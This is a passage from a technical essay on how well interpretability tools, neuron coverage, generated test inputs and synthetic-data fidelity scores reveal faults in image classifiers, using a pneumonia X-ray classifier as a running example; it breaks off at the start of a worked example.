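Casper and colleagues consider patch and natural-feature trojans discoverable, because at least one method across the two studies helped people find each of them. Style trojans remained hard to find, which is a concern for medical images, where scanners and their settings can change the look of a whole picture.

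### Planted faults and natural ones

Trojans may be easier to find than natural faults because, as Casper and colleagues point out, planting one tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and output. The researchers also chose the wrong classes at random, so a smiley in a picture of a bullfrog looks out of place. A natural false cue usually fits its class. For example, a ruler beside a skin tumour looks normal, and a developer might not question it.

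In other ways, trojans may be harder to find than lettering on pneumonia images. The researchers put the smiley in about 1 in 3,000 training images. With 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, that would be about 430 smiley images, alongside about 1,280 ordinary photographs of bullfrogs. If lettering appeared on every pneumonia image, it would make up much more of what the network learned about pneumonia, and an optimised image might be more likely to show it.

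Casper and colleagues also used SNAFUE to look for natural faults in a ResNet-18 without trojans. They pasted small natural images into pictures from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, trying to make the network mistake that class for each of five similar ones. Of the 50,000 small images they selected, 3,451 (6.9%) caused the intended error at least half the time. Of pieces cut from photographs of the intended wrong class, 10.4% did. Some of the faults are easy to understand. A cat could make the network mistake an envelope for a carton, and young children could make it mistake a tandem for a tricycle, probably because cats appear with cartons, and children with tricycles, in the training data.

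When the researchers used SNAFUE to find natural images that would make the network misclassify clothing as traffic objects such as fire engines, only one of 1,000 images worked at least half the time. The network may have had few such faults, or SNAFUE may have missed them. We can't tell which because the network's actual faults weren't known beforehand.

A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a network is sound. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance of a serious false cue, and uses a tool that finds half of these cues and never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds nothing, the chance falls only to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.70), or about 18%. For a cue like the style trojans, which the tools hardly ever revealed, the chance would stay close to 30%.

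### Naming a classifier's cues in words

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) combines activation maximisation with a written report. The method starts from a sentence such as "a picture of a …", and BERT, a language model, fills the gap. A diffusion model generates an image from the completed sentence, and the classifier under study scores the image. DEXTER then uses the gradient of the score to steer BERT towards words that raise it. Finally, GPT-4o mini describes 50 of the images that the classifier assigned to the intended class and summarises which cues the classifier seems to use.

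The clearest test used Waterbirds, a collection in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. For a classifier trained on it, DEXTER found the words "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for water birds, and "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for land birds. All eight words describe backgrounds, which the classifier was known to rely on. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, few blonde people are men, and DEXTER's words for "blonde" were "woman", "person", "head" and "girl".

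Carnemolla and colleagues then used the words to sort the training images into groups, such as water birds on land, and trained a new classifier, giving more weight to the groups with the worst results.

| | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.6% | 97.3% | 47.7% | 94.9% |
| Groups from DEXTER's words | 90.5% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 91.7% |
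| Groups from known labels | 89.9% | 91.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |

The words worked about as well as the true group labels. DEXTER found the words without training images, but sorting the images and training the new classifier required the data.

The evidence for the written reports is weaker. Carnemolla and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties, one on balanced data and another on data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. A hundred people rated how accurately the reports described the presence or absence of this bias, averaging 4.0 out of 5. However, the question told them which bias the researchers had planted. Asking them to work out from the reports which classifier was biased would have been a better test.

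The sample report on the biased classifier's younger group lists an excess of men, but only after possible biases in skin tone and facial features, which the researchers had not planted. Those biases might be real, since nobody had established that the classifier was free of them. But a developer who didn't know which bias had been planted could easily have started with the wrong problem.

Carnemolla and colleagues also checked whether the cues in the reports affect classification. They took the main cue from each of 30 reports on ImageNet classes and added it to the prompt "a picture of a [class]". The share of generated images that the classifier assigned to the right class rose from 64.7% to 81.1%. It increased for 20 classes, stayed at 100% for seven and fell for three. The largest drop was for "rifle", where adding "individuals in dark clothing" reduced the share by 17 percentage points.

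This check has a gap because the cue also affects what the diffusion model draws. For "puck", the share rose from 0% to 79%. The classifier may rely on the surroundings of a hockey game, or the diffusion model may draw a better puck when the prompt mentions hockey. Adding or removing the cue in real photographs would help separate the two explanations.

### Medical images

Carnemolla and colleagues tested DEXTER on photographs of objects, birds and faces, and the trojan benchmark also used ordinary photographs. *TextCAVs* (2024) comes closer to medical use, with experiments on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays. However, the method's perfect score on the secret trojans came from ImageNet and may not hold for X-rays.

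A manufacturer using DEXTER on an X-ray classifier would probably need a diffusion model trained on X-rays and a vocabulary that includes radiological signs. Even then, DEXTER could find only cues that the vocabulary can describe and the diffusion model can generate. It might find letters in the corner of an image, but probably not a slight difference in grain between two scanners.

The manufacturer could run its own trojan test. It could add a harmless mark to some of the pneumonia images in a copy of the training data, train a second classifier on that copy, and ask colleagues who don't know about the mark to look for the fault. If they can't find it, then finding nothing in the real product with the same method is only weak evidence that the product has no such fault.

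### Synthesised images shown to living neurons

Three studies from 2019 tested synthesised images on animals. In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, Walker and colleagues recorded thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex of mice as they viewed natural images. They trained a network to predict each neuron's response, used activation maximisation to find the image predicted to activate it most, and showed that image to the same mouse. These images activated the neurons more strongly than control images, including those derived from a simpler, linear model. Many also had more complex shapes than the striped patches that neuroscientists had long considered ideal for this area.

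In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo recorded from V4, an intermediate visual area, in macaques. At about two thirds of the recording sites they tested, synthesised images produced more activity than any of the natural-looking images, typically by about 40%. They also tried to activate one site while keeping its neighbours quiet, but this only partly worked.

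In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Neural Network Reveals Coding Principles and Neuronal Preferences*, Ponce and colleagues searched for images that strongly activate a neuron without using a model of the neuron. They showed macaques images from a generator network and recorded neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a later visual area. A genetic algorithm kept and recombined the generator's input codes for the images that made a neuron fire most. The resulting images activated neurons more than large numbers of natural images did. Some looked like animals or familiar people, while others resembled nothing nameable.

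In the first two studies, the strong responses confirm that the network's predictions held for a real brain, even for images unlike its training images. So these experiments are good evidence that the search works, but they don't show that a person who looks at the image will understand the neuron.

A strong response also confirms the prediction only at the extreme, as with the two lung classifiers that shared an optimised X-ray. Ponce and colleagues provided some evidence beyond the extreme. They found that a neuron's response to a new image was partly predictable from its similarity to the evolved one.

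Even the image that activates a neuron most strongly can change with the animal's behaviour. Franke and colleagues (2022), in *State-dependent pupil dilation rapidly shifts visual feature selectivity*, found that neurons in the visual cortex of mice became more sensitive to ultraviolet light when the animals were active and their pupils widened. An image optimised for a resting mouse may therefore no longer be the best one a few seconds later, if the mouse has started to run.

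## Whether strongly activating inputs measure robustness

A manufacturer that has synthesised strongly activating inputs might also offer them as evidence of robustness. It could argue that the optimised images look sensible, so the classifier relies on sensible features and will still work when a hospital changes its scanner. Or it could argue that its test images activate nearly every unit, so the tests have exercised everything the network does. Both arguments use activations to predict how well the network will perform on changed inputs. Researchers have tested these ideas mainly on photographs and handwritten digits.

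### Confident answers to meaningless images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that a network classifies with high confidence. They used LeNet, a small network that classifies handwritten digits, and AlexNet, trained on ImageNet. Their evolutionary algorithm changed images at random and kept each change that raised the network's confidence in some class. It either changed pixels independently or changed a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), which generates images that tend to have regular patterns.

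| Network | Image made from | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Independent pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet | Independent pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

People could not recognise most of these images, which looked like static or abstract patterns. Even in the least successful combination, AlexNet assigned images to 45 of its 1,000 classes with at least 99% confidence. Gradient ascent also produced mostly unrecognisable images that were classified with 99.99% confidence.

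The patterns included features of the objects they were classified as. The "baseball" image had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" image had a grid of buttons. Many images repeated one element, and removing the extra copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues took this as a sign that networks learn parts and textures more than the overall structure of an object.

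Their main explanation is that a classifier divides up all possible images, including the vast majority that no camera will ever take. Suppose an X-ray classifier used a single measurement x, with a typical value of 1 in healthy patients and 3 in patients with pneumonia:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(x − 2)))

A typical pneumonia patient gets a score of 0.88. An artificial input with x = 7 gets 0.99995, although no patient has an x that high. The classifier's errors depend on how many patients fall on the wrong side of x = 2, which the score at x = 7 doesn't show.

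The experiments support this separation between fooling and ordinary errors. LeNet was easier to fool than AlexNet, even though it misclassified only 0.94% of ordinary test digits, while AlexNet's first answer was wrong for 42.6% of photographs. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, but a second experiment used the same task. The researchers retrained AlexNet with 9,000 fooling images as an extra class. When they repeated the search, the median confidence in the images it produced fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, while the error rate on ordinary images stayed about the same.

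Part of that improvement came from the network learning to recognise the drawing method. The retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures drawn with CPPNs, which visitors to a website had bred by choosing their favourites, into the class for fooling images. A developer who retrains on optimised inputs and then finds that the search fails may have taught the network to recognise the style of images the search produces. LeNet did not improve even after 15 rounds of retraining.

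The fooling images do show that a high score is no evidence that the input is a chest X-ray, so the manufacturer needs a separate check to reject unsuitable inputs, such as the earlier picture of a knee. Averaging the confidence of several networks may not be enough to reject them. When Nguyen and colleagues averaged three networks with different designs, the search still found images that scored at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

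### Readable images from adversarially trained networks

If meaningless optimised images coexist with good ordinary performance, recognisable ones might still indicate something better. The best evidence for a connection comes from adversarial training, which teaches a network to give the right answer even after an attacker has slightly changed the image. Training normally looks for weights that make the average error small. Adversarial training looks for weights θ that make the average of the worst nearby error small:

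θ* = arg min average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a training image, y its correct label, δ the attacker's change to the image, and ‖δ‖ the length of that change. The loss measures how wrong the network's answer is.

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, trained ResNet-50 in this way with ε = 3. They then maximised units in the layer just before the output, without any penalty or other prior. This produced recognisable features, such as stripes, in the adversarially trained network, but often gave a meaningless image resembling the starting image in an ordinary ResNet-50. In the adversarially trained network, maximising the same unit from different starting images produced the same feature, which also appeared in the real test images that activated the unit most.

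The earlier speckle example, in which an invisible shift of 0.01 in every pixel strongly raised the activation, helps explain the difference. The length of that change is √65,536 × 0.01 = 2.56, which is within the limit of 3, so an attacker could use it during training, and training would penalise the network for relying on it. To perform well, the network must rely on patterns that such a small change can't create or remove. These tend to be larger shapes that people also notice, and activation maximisation then follows slopes that belong to those shapes. Engstrom and colleagues describe adversarial training as a prior placed on the network itself, because it makes the network insensitive to changes that people ignore.

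So there is a real link between readable optimised images and robustness to small adversarial changes. But adversarial training costs accuracy on ordinary images. The following figures are for ImageNet:

| Network | Correct on ordinary images | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ordinary training | 73.36% | 0.35% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.13% | 0.13% |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 57.90% | 35.16% |

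The network with the most readable images was 18 percentage points less accurate on ordinary photographs. A hospital that never faces an attacker would do better with the ordinary version. The attack figures also cover only one type of change. If a bedside machine brightened every pixel of the X-ray by 0.1, the change would have a length of 25.6, more than eight times the limit used in training. The figures in the table don't show whether the network could handle that. Benchmarks of corrupted images measure robustness to such changes more directly.

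A readable image doesn't show that a network is robust, because a prior can make the image readable without changing the network. VITAL and the diffusion methods produce realistic images of what an ordinary network responds to, but that network remains just as easy to attack. A network whose design gives better images isn't necessarily more robust either. VGG networks tend to give better visualisations than other ordinary classifiers, but under attack on a simplified, nine-class version of ImageNet, VGG16 classified only 2.17% of images correctly, compared with 4.74% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Geirhos, Bareeva and their co-authors also showed that someone can manipulate the visualisation with little effect on accuracy.

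Failing to find a readable image may be slightly more informative than finding one. If a search without any prior returns only noise, the developer has some reason to suspect that tiny changes could mislead the network. Running an attack on real X-rays would be better, though, because their diagnoses are known and the attack gives an accuracy figure.

### Neuron coverage

The argument that a test set is thorough because it activates many units comes from software testing. Programmers often measure code coverage, which is the share of a program's code that runs during the tests. If the tests never run a line, they can't reveal a fault in it. For networks this measure is almost useless. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that for most of their networks a single random input ran 100% of the code but activated less than 10% of the neurons. They proposed counting neurons instead:

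neuron coverage = neurons that at least one test input activates above a threshold t / all neurons

Suppose a network has four neurons and the test set has three images:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Image B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Image C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

With t = 0, the images cover neurons 1, 2 and 3, so coverage is 75%. With t = 0.5, they cover only neurons 1 and 3, so coverage is 50%. The calculation uses neither the network's answers nor the correct labels, so coverage with t = 0 would still be 75% if all three answers were wrong.

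The threshold greatly affects coverage in real networks. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues scaled the activations in each layer to between 0 and 1 and measured coverage for sets of 100 unaltered images. The average over eight networks was 85.6% at t = 0 and 1.2% at t = 0.75. A manufacturer's report of "85% coverage" therefore means little without the threshold. High coverage is also easy to reach at a low threshold. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019), Sekhon and Fleming cite experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all the neurons.

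Later measures divide each neuron's range more finely. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines one of them, strong neuron activation coverage, as the share of neurons that a test set pushes above their highest activation on the training data. If the highest training activations in the example were 0.8, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6, only neuron 1 would count, and coverage would be 25%. Optimised inputs can easily raise this figure, since they often activate a neuron far more strongly than real images do. A manufacturer could therefore report high coverage using images that no scanner will produce.

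### How DeepXplore searches for errors

DeepXplore is closely related to activation maximisation, but it starts from real inputs and compares several networks that do the same job. With three networks, it changes an input x to maximise

F₂(x) + F₃(x) − λ₁F₁(x) + λ₂a(x)

Here F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the probabilities that the networks assign to the original class, and a(x) is the activation of a neuron that no test has yet activated. The first three terms push one network to disagree with the other two, and the last term raises coverage. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance among the terms. The search stops when the networks disagree because, if the altered input still has a correct answer, at least one network must be wrong.

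This method needs no labels and restricts the changes to keep the inputs realistic. For images, it can brighten or darken the whole picture, cover one rectangle, or add small black specks that imitate dirt on the lens. Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks on photographs, digits, driving scenes and two kinds of malware, and found thousands of disagreements. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left on the original picture but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker one. Retraining on the generated inputs improved accuracy by up to 3%.

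A developer could learn a lot from the driving example, because roads do get darker and the correct direction stays the same when they do. But comparing networks can miss faults they all share. For example, three X-ray classifiers trained on images with the same hospital lettering might all rely on the lettering and agree on the wrong answer.

Pei and colleagues also report that their inputs achieved about 34% higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs. This shows that the search can raise coverage, but not that the higher coverage exposed the errors, because the search also targeted disagreements directly. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li, Ma and colleagues make this objection to coverage-guided testing in general. They think the faults found in earlier studies are more likely due to the search for adversarial inputs than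 to high coverage.

### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Harel-Canada and colleagues separated the two effects by adding a coverage term to two standard adversarial attacks and varying its weight. They generated 2,095 test sets of 100 images each and checked whether sets with higher coverage contained more successful attacks. They calculated the correlation separately for each of 64 combinations of network, attack and threshold. It was strongly positive in only two, both from the same small digit network under the same attack, and negative in 33.

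As the weight on coverage rose from 0 to 100,000, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% to 35%. Some of this decline is expected, because the same small changes had to both increase coverage and make the attack succeed. The researchers counted a successful attack as a detected fault, so they measured only how well a test set exposes sensitivity to small adversarial changes. Coverage could be a better guide to other faults, but these experiments give no reason to expect that.

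Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural and the network's answers more lopsided. In one experiment, the researchers started with 30 correctly classified images of each digit and altered them to raise coverage by about 40%. The network then answered "8" for 45% of them. Images of an 8 activate more neurons than most other digits do, so pushing images towards "8" was an easy way to raise coverage.

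A network with many neurons also has far more combinations of activity than coverage can record. Harel-Canada and colleagues give the example of one neuron that detects vehicles and another that detects stop signs. A single image with both gives 100% coverage, but it doesn't test what happens when only one of them is present. Twenty neurons have 2²⁰, or about a million, patterns of active and inactive neurons, yet one image that activates all 20 would give full coverage. The researchers warn against making coverage the goal of test generation, though they don't call it useless.

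Coverage might still help if developers raised it during training. Piat, Fadili and Jurie (2023), in *Exploring the Connection between Neuron Coverage and Adversarial Robustness in DNN Classifiers*, tested this with a measure of how evenly each neuron's activations spread over its range. Their attack, PGD, takes several gradient steps while keeping the change to each pixel small. These are their results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

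| Training method | Correct on ordinary images | Correct under PGD | Correct under PGD with a coverage term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82% | 13% | 79% |
| Ordinary, with a coverage term | 81% | 28% | 73% |
| Adversarial, using PGD | 79% | 71% | 81% |
| Adversarial, using PGD with a coverage term | 77% | 34% | 80% |

Neuron coverage helped a little, raising accuracy under attack from 13% to 28%. Ordinary adversarial training raised it to 71%, but adding coverage to that training removed nearly two thirds of the gain. Adding coverage to the attack made it almost harmless. Piat and colleagues conclude that neuron coverage is not a relevant measure of robustness, which seems fair for adversarial changes.

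Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020) reached a similar result in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* by retraining networks on images from DeepHunter, a coverage-guided generator. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, the 2020 paper's measures of quality did not rise with coverage, and DeepHunter was less effective than PGD.

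### When the generated test is itself wrong

Counting errors on generated inputs makes sense only if the inputs are valid. Harel-Canada and colleagues ran DeepXplore and a related tool, DeepTest, and found that many driving scenes had turned completely white but kept their original steering angles as labels. Nobody could steer correctly from a white picture, so a wrong answer on one doesn't measure the network's ability to drive. DeepXplore's lighting rule probably allowed this because it adds the same amount to every pixel and limits the result to the permitted range, whose maximum is white.

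A broader study, *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022), suggests that most generated inputs are recognisable. It examined five generators on three classification tasks, using two automatic validators and 220 human assessors. The automatic validators accepted 84% of the inputs as belonging to the task's domain, but some inputs no longer matched their expected label. For example, a generator might close the gap in a handwritten 5 until it looks like a 6, and the test would then count the answer "6" as an error.

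A failure rate can be very uncertain even if only 16% of the inputs are invalid. Suppose a developer generates 1,000 images, of which 840 are valid, and the classifier gives an unexpected answer for 200. If all 160 invalid images are among those 200, the classifier failed on only 40 of 840 valid images, or 4.8%. If none are, it failed on 200 of 840, or 23.8%. The lower figure may be closer to the truth, because a search for failures is likely to collect images with no right answer. Changed labels would add uncertainty.

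Newer test generators try to avoid invalid inputs by changing the latent code from which a generator network produces an image, as some activation maximisation methods do. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) presents HyNeA, which steers a diffusion model without needing a specially prepared dataset. The paper describes inputs from generative methods as "in-distribution", meaning from the same distribution as the real data. This is true only as far as the generator has learned that distribution. A diffusion model trained at one hospital may produce realistic X-rays in that hospital's style but none that resemble X-rays from a bedside machine.

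Test results also depend on how a developer searches a generator's codes. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) compared two ways of restricting these codes, on digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10. One mixed codes and used binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible mixtures. The other restricted codes at random. Mixing revealed more faults and produced more valid and more varied images.

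Both methods looked for images near the boundary between two classes. These images help show where a classifier's output changes, but they are also the hardest to label. If a generator gradually turns a 3 into an 8, people may disagree about the images in the middle. With generated X-rays, even several radiologists might not be able to determine the correct label, because there is no patient whose later course could confirm the diagnosis.

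Comparisons between generators also depend on which measures researchers use. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025) compares DeepHunter and three other tools on networks of different sizes. It uses two measures of how often the tools cause errors, one of how similar the altered image looks to the original, and one of how large the change is. Similarity is a reasonable substitute for validity when the change is tiny. But a realistic change of scanner, which can alter every pixel without changing the diagnosis, would lower the similarity score, and a small change that erases a faint shadow could leave the score high.

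### From a suspected weakness to a failure rate

A valid image with a correct label still doesn't provide a failure rate by itself. The rate in use depends on how often each condition occurs:

failure rate = sum over all conditions of (share of cases × failure rate under that condition)

Suppose a search produces 500 X-rays of pneumonia that the classifier misses. Of these, 450 are rotated by 20 degrees and 50 have low contrast. These counts don't show that rotation is the bigger problem, because rotated images may have been easier for the search to find. A hospital might find that only 0.1% of its pneumonia X-rays are rotated that far, while 5% have low contrast.

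The developer can then collect real low-contrast X-rays with confirmed pneumonia. If the classifier misses 30% of them and 10% of the rest, it misses 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 10% = 11% overall. Even if it missed every rotated image, rotation would add less than 0.1 percentage points. The 5% comes from the hospital's records and the 30% from labelled real cases. Without the search, the developer might not have thought to test low contrast.

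An input from activation maximisation can also suggest what to test on real cases, though it usually needs more interpretation. If there are too few real cases, the manufacturer could generate synthetic ones, but would have to show that they resemble real X-rays closely enough for the failure rate measured on them to apply to real cases.

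## How resemblance to real data is measured and what it guarantees

Researchers usually show that synthetic X-rays are close enough to real ones with a fidelity score, which rates their overall resemblance. Such scores guarantee very little about the errors of a particular classifier. Comparing the classifier's results on a few hundred matched real and synthetic cases is more informative.

### Comparing statistics

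The simplest measures compare one variable at a time, such as average age or the share of patients with a certain diagnosis. Suppose 20% of real patients have severe pneumonia, 20% have their X-ray taken in bed, and 15% are in both groups, because very ill patients often can't stand. A generator that gets both 20% figures right but combines them at random will put only 4% of its patients in both groups. A test set of 1,000 synthetic cases would contain about 40 of these difficult X-rays instead of 150, but comparing one variable at a time would still show a perfect match.

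Comparing pairs of variables would reveal this mistake but would miss others. Suppose half of a clinic's patients take drug A, half take drug B independently of A, and the clinic prescribes drug C to every patient who takes exactly one of the two, and to no one else. Taking A doesn't change a patient's chance of taking C, and neither does taking B, so every correlation between two drugs is zero. A generator that gave each patient each drug with probability one half, independently of the others, would reproduce every average and every correlation, but half of its patients would have a combination that the clinic never prescribes.

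*Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (Tao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) says that evaluators rely on such summaries partly because the distance between two whole distributions is hard to estimate when the data have many variables.

### Scores for generated images

Images have too many pixels for this kind of comparison to be useful. Evaluators therefore usually feed real and synthetic images into a network that someone has already trained, and compare the activations inside it. The best-known score, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), treats each set of activations as a bell-shaped distribution and compares their means and spreads. For a single activation, the formula is

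FID = (difference between the means)² + (difference between the standard deviations)²

Suppose the activation has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 on real X-rays. One generator produces X-rays with a mean of 6 and the same standard deviation, so their activations are too high on average. Another produces X-rays with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, so they are typical but too similar to each other. Both generators get an FID of 1. The second would be worse for safety testing if it left out unusual patients, but FID can't show that. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, criticise FID for mixing up these two problems.

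A generator's precision is the share of its synthetic images that lie close to real ones, and its recall is the share of real images that lie close to synthetic ones. For precision, a synthetic image counts as close to a real image if it is no farther away than, say, that real image's second-nearest real neighbour. Recall uses the same rule with real and synthetic images swapped.

One unusual image can distort these measures. Suppose an activation has the values 1, 2, 3 and 10 on four real images, and 6, 7, 8 and 9 on four synthetic ones. The second-nearest real neighbour of 10 is 2, so the neighbourhood of 10 extends from 2 to 18 and contains all four synthetic images. Precision is therefore 100%, even though three of the four real images have no synthetic image near them.

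Naeem and colleagues found that precision and recall also fail to detect when two distributions are identical. They proposed density and coverage as replacements. Density counts how many real neighbourhoods each synthetic image falls into, so an outlier's large neighbourhood counts for less. Coverage is the share of real neighbourhoods that contain at least one synthetic image. In the example, density is 0.5, where about 1 would be normal, and coverage is 25%.

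The replacements have problems too. *Position* (2025) applied simple sanity checks with defined pass criteria to fidelity and diversity metrics, and reports that every metric failed many of them. All these scores also depend on the network that supplies the activations. If that network was trained on everyday photographs, its activations may not reflect the fine grain that distinguishes images from two X-ray machines, even though that grain may affect the pneumonia classifier.

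### From a distance to a guarantee

Total variation distance does give a guarantee. It is half the sum of the differences between the real and synthetic shares of every kind of case. Suppose there are only three kinds of pneumonia X-ray, and that within each kind the synthetic images are perfect:

| Kind of X-ray | Share of real cases | Share of synthetic cases | Classifier's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
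| Standing patient, clear signs | 50% | 70% | 2% |
| Standing patient, faint signs | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Bedside machine | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The distance is (20 + 10 + 10) / 2 = 20 percentage points. For any one classifier,

|real error − synthetic error| ≤ total variation distance

This holds because the distance is also the largest difference between any set of cases' share of the real data and its share of the synthetic data, and the cases a classifier gets wrong are one such set. In the table, the real error is 10% and the synthetic error is 6.4%, a difference of only 3.6 points. A classifier that was always right about clear signs and always wrong about the rest would have a real error of 50% and a synthetic error of 30%, a difference of the full 20 points.

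The distance must be measured between labelled cases, meaning images together with their diagnoses. If a generator produced perfect images but gave 5% of them the wrong diagnosis, the distance would be 5 points.

The bound can be tighter if the synthetic data include every kind of case. In the table, no kind is more than twice as common in reality as in the synthetic set, so the real error is at most twice the synthetic error, or 12.8%. The total variation bound is 26.4%. But if the generator never produces bedside images, the ratio of their real frequency to their synthetic frequency is infinite, and the bound based on that ratio puts no limit on the real error.

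### Telling real from synthetic

Nobody can list every kind of X-ray, so a developer has to estimate the distance from samples. One way is to train a second classifier to tell real images from synthetic ones, and test it on images it hasn't seen. Its balanced accuracy, a, is the average of the share of real images it recognises as real and the share of synthetic images it recognises as synthetic. Tao and colleagues show that

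total variation distance ≥ 2a − 1

In the table, the best strategy is to label an X-ray synthetic if it shows clear signs and the patient is standing, and real otherwise. This strategy is right for 70% of synthetic images and 50% of real ones, so a is 60% and the formula gives 20 points, which equals the distance. A less capable classifier gives a lower figure, and one that only guesses gives zero, however different the synthetic and real images are.

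The test can therefore show that two sets of images differ, but not that they are close. If a real-versus-synthetic classifier reaches 90% accuracy, the distance is at least 80 points, so the guarantee can't be tighter than 80 points. A manufacturer that measured a 12% error on those synthetic images could conclude only that the real error is between 0 and an upper limit of at least 92%. A guarantee of 3 points would require that no possible classifier exceed 51.5% accuracy. Adding the diagnoses doesn't help, because the distance between labelled cases is at least as large as the distance between the images alone.

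Modern synthetic images are far from meeting that standard. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, took 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears and had a model describe each one. They gave the descriptions to four current image generators, which produced 32,200 counterparts, many of them photorealistic. A network trained to distinguish the real images from the synthetic ones was almost perfectly accurate.

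### Why images can be close and still easy to separate

A Wasserstein distance measures how far one would have to move the synthetic data to turn them into the real data. FID is a version of this distance. Odunlami and colleagues point out that a Wasserstein distance can be arbitrarily small even when the two sets do not overlap.

Suppose real measurements are always even thousandths, such as 0.002 and 0.004, and synthetic ones are always odd thousandths, such as 0.003 and 0.005. Every synthetic value is within 0.001 of a real one, but its last digit identifies it as synthetic. A flexible enough classifier could be right about every synthetic value and wrong about every real one, and no amount of testing on synthetic data would reveal the errors.

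Odunlami and colleagues deliberately trained a network on synthetic animals with correct labels and real animals with reversed labels. Its error rate was as low as 0.5% on synthetic images and as high as 99.25% on real ones. They say that ordinary training would almost certainly never produce such a network. But it shows that, without further assumptions, good performance on synthetic images can't rule out poor performance on real ones.

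One such assumption is that neither the network's output nor the true probability of each label changes abruptly between similar images. Each correctly classified synthetic image then also provides evidence about the real images in its neighbourhood. Odunlami and colleagues prove that the avoidable part of the error on real images is at most the share of real images outside these neighbourhoods. A manufacturer could hardly calculate this share for X-rays, because it would need to know how quickly the true probability of pneumonia can change between images.

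Their most encouraging result came from 90 ordinary networks, drawn from 14 design families and trained only on synthetic images. Networks with higher error on synthetic test images also tended to have higher error on real ones. For the best generator, Qwen-Image, the synthetic error accounted for 92% of the variation in the real error (r² = 0.92).

This correlation helps more with choosing between networks than with measuring the error of one. If the real error were always twice the synthetic error plus 5 points, r² would be 1, but a network with a synthetic error of 12% would have a real error of 29%. All 90 networks had also learned from synthetic images, whereas a medical device maker would normally have trained on real ones, so the relationship might differ. Odunlami and colleagues still call for rigorous validation on real data. *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (Tao,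 Xu and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes a real test set as "the only reliable arbiter" of whether synthetic data improve training. This is a different team from the one that studied total variation.

### A narrower claim

The total variation guarantee is weak because it has to hold for every possible classifier, including one that detects traces left by the generator. A manufacturer has only one classifier to test, and those traces may make synthetic X-rays easy to identify as synthetic without affecting that classifier's pneumonia score.

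The manufacturer can therefore make the narrower claim that the synthetic data reproduce this classifier's errors under one specified change, such as the change from standing to bedside X-rays. It could find 400 patients who had both kinds of X-ray on the same day, alter each standing image to imitate the bedside machine, and run the classifier on both the imitation and the real bedside image. These patients supply the paired real data, in which each real case is matched to one synthetic counterpart. The manufacturer could also make the same alteration to 10,000 standing X-rays of patients who never had a bedside one.

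The statistical method for combining the two sets is called prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, apply it to testing AI models. It uses the many cheap results to get a precise but possibly biased estimate, and the few expensive ones to measure and remove the bias:

corrected error = error on the large synthetic set + (real error in the pairs − synthetic error in the pairs)

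Boyeau and colleagues used this method with real images labelled by an AI model, so their evidence isn't about synthetic images. They estimated the accuracy of five ImageNet classifiers, using each classifier's own confidence as the automatic signal. Their estimates were about as precise as they would have been with 50% more labelled images.

Robotics researchers have since applied the method to artificial test cases. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) presents SureSim, which combines a small number of paired real and simulated trials with many simulated ones. This is closer to the X-ray case, because a simulator can't take a real scene as input, so someone has to build a simulated counterpart first.

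### A worked example

Suppose the classifier gets 12% of the 10,000 synthetic cases wrong. The numbers are invented. The 400 pairs turn out as follows:

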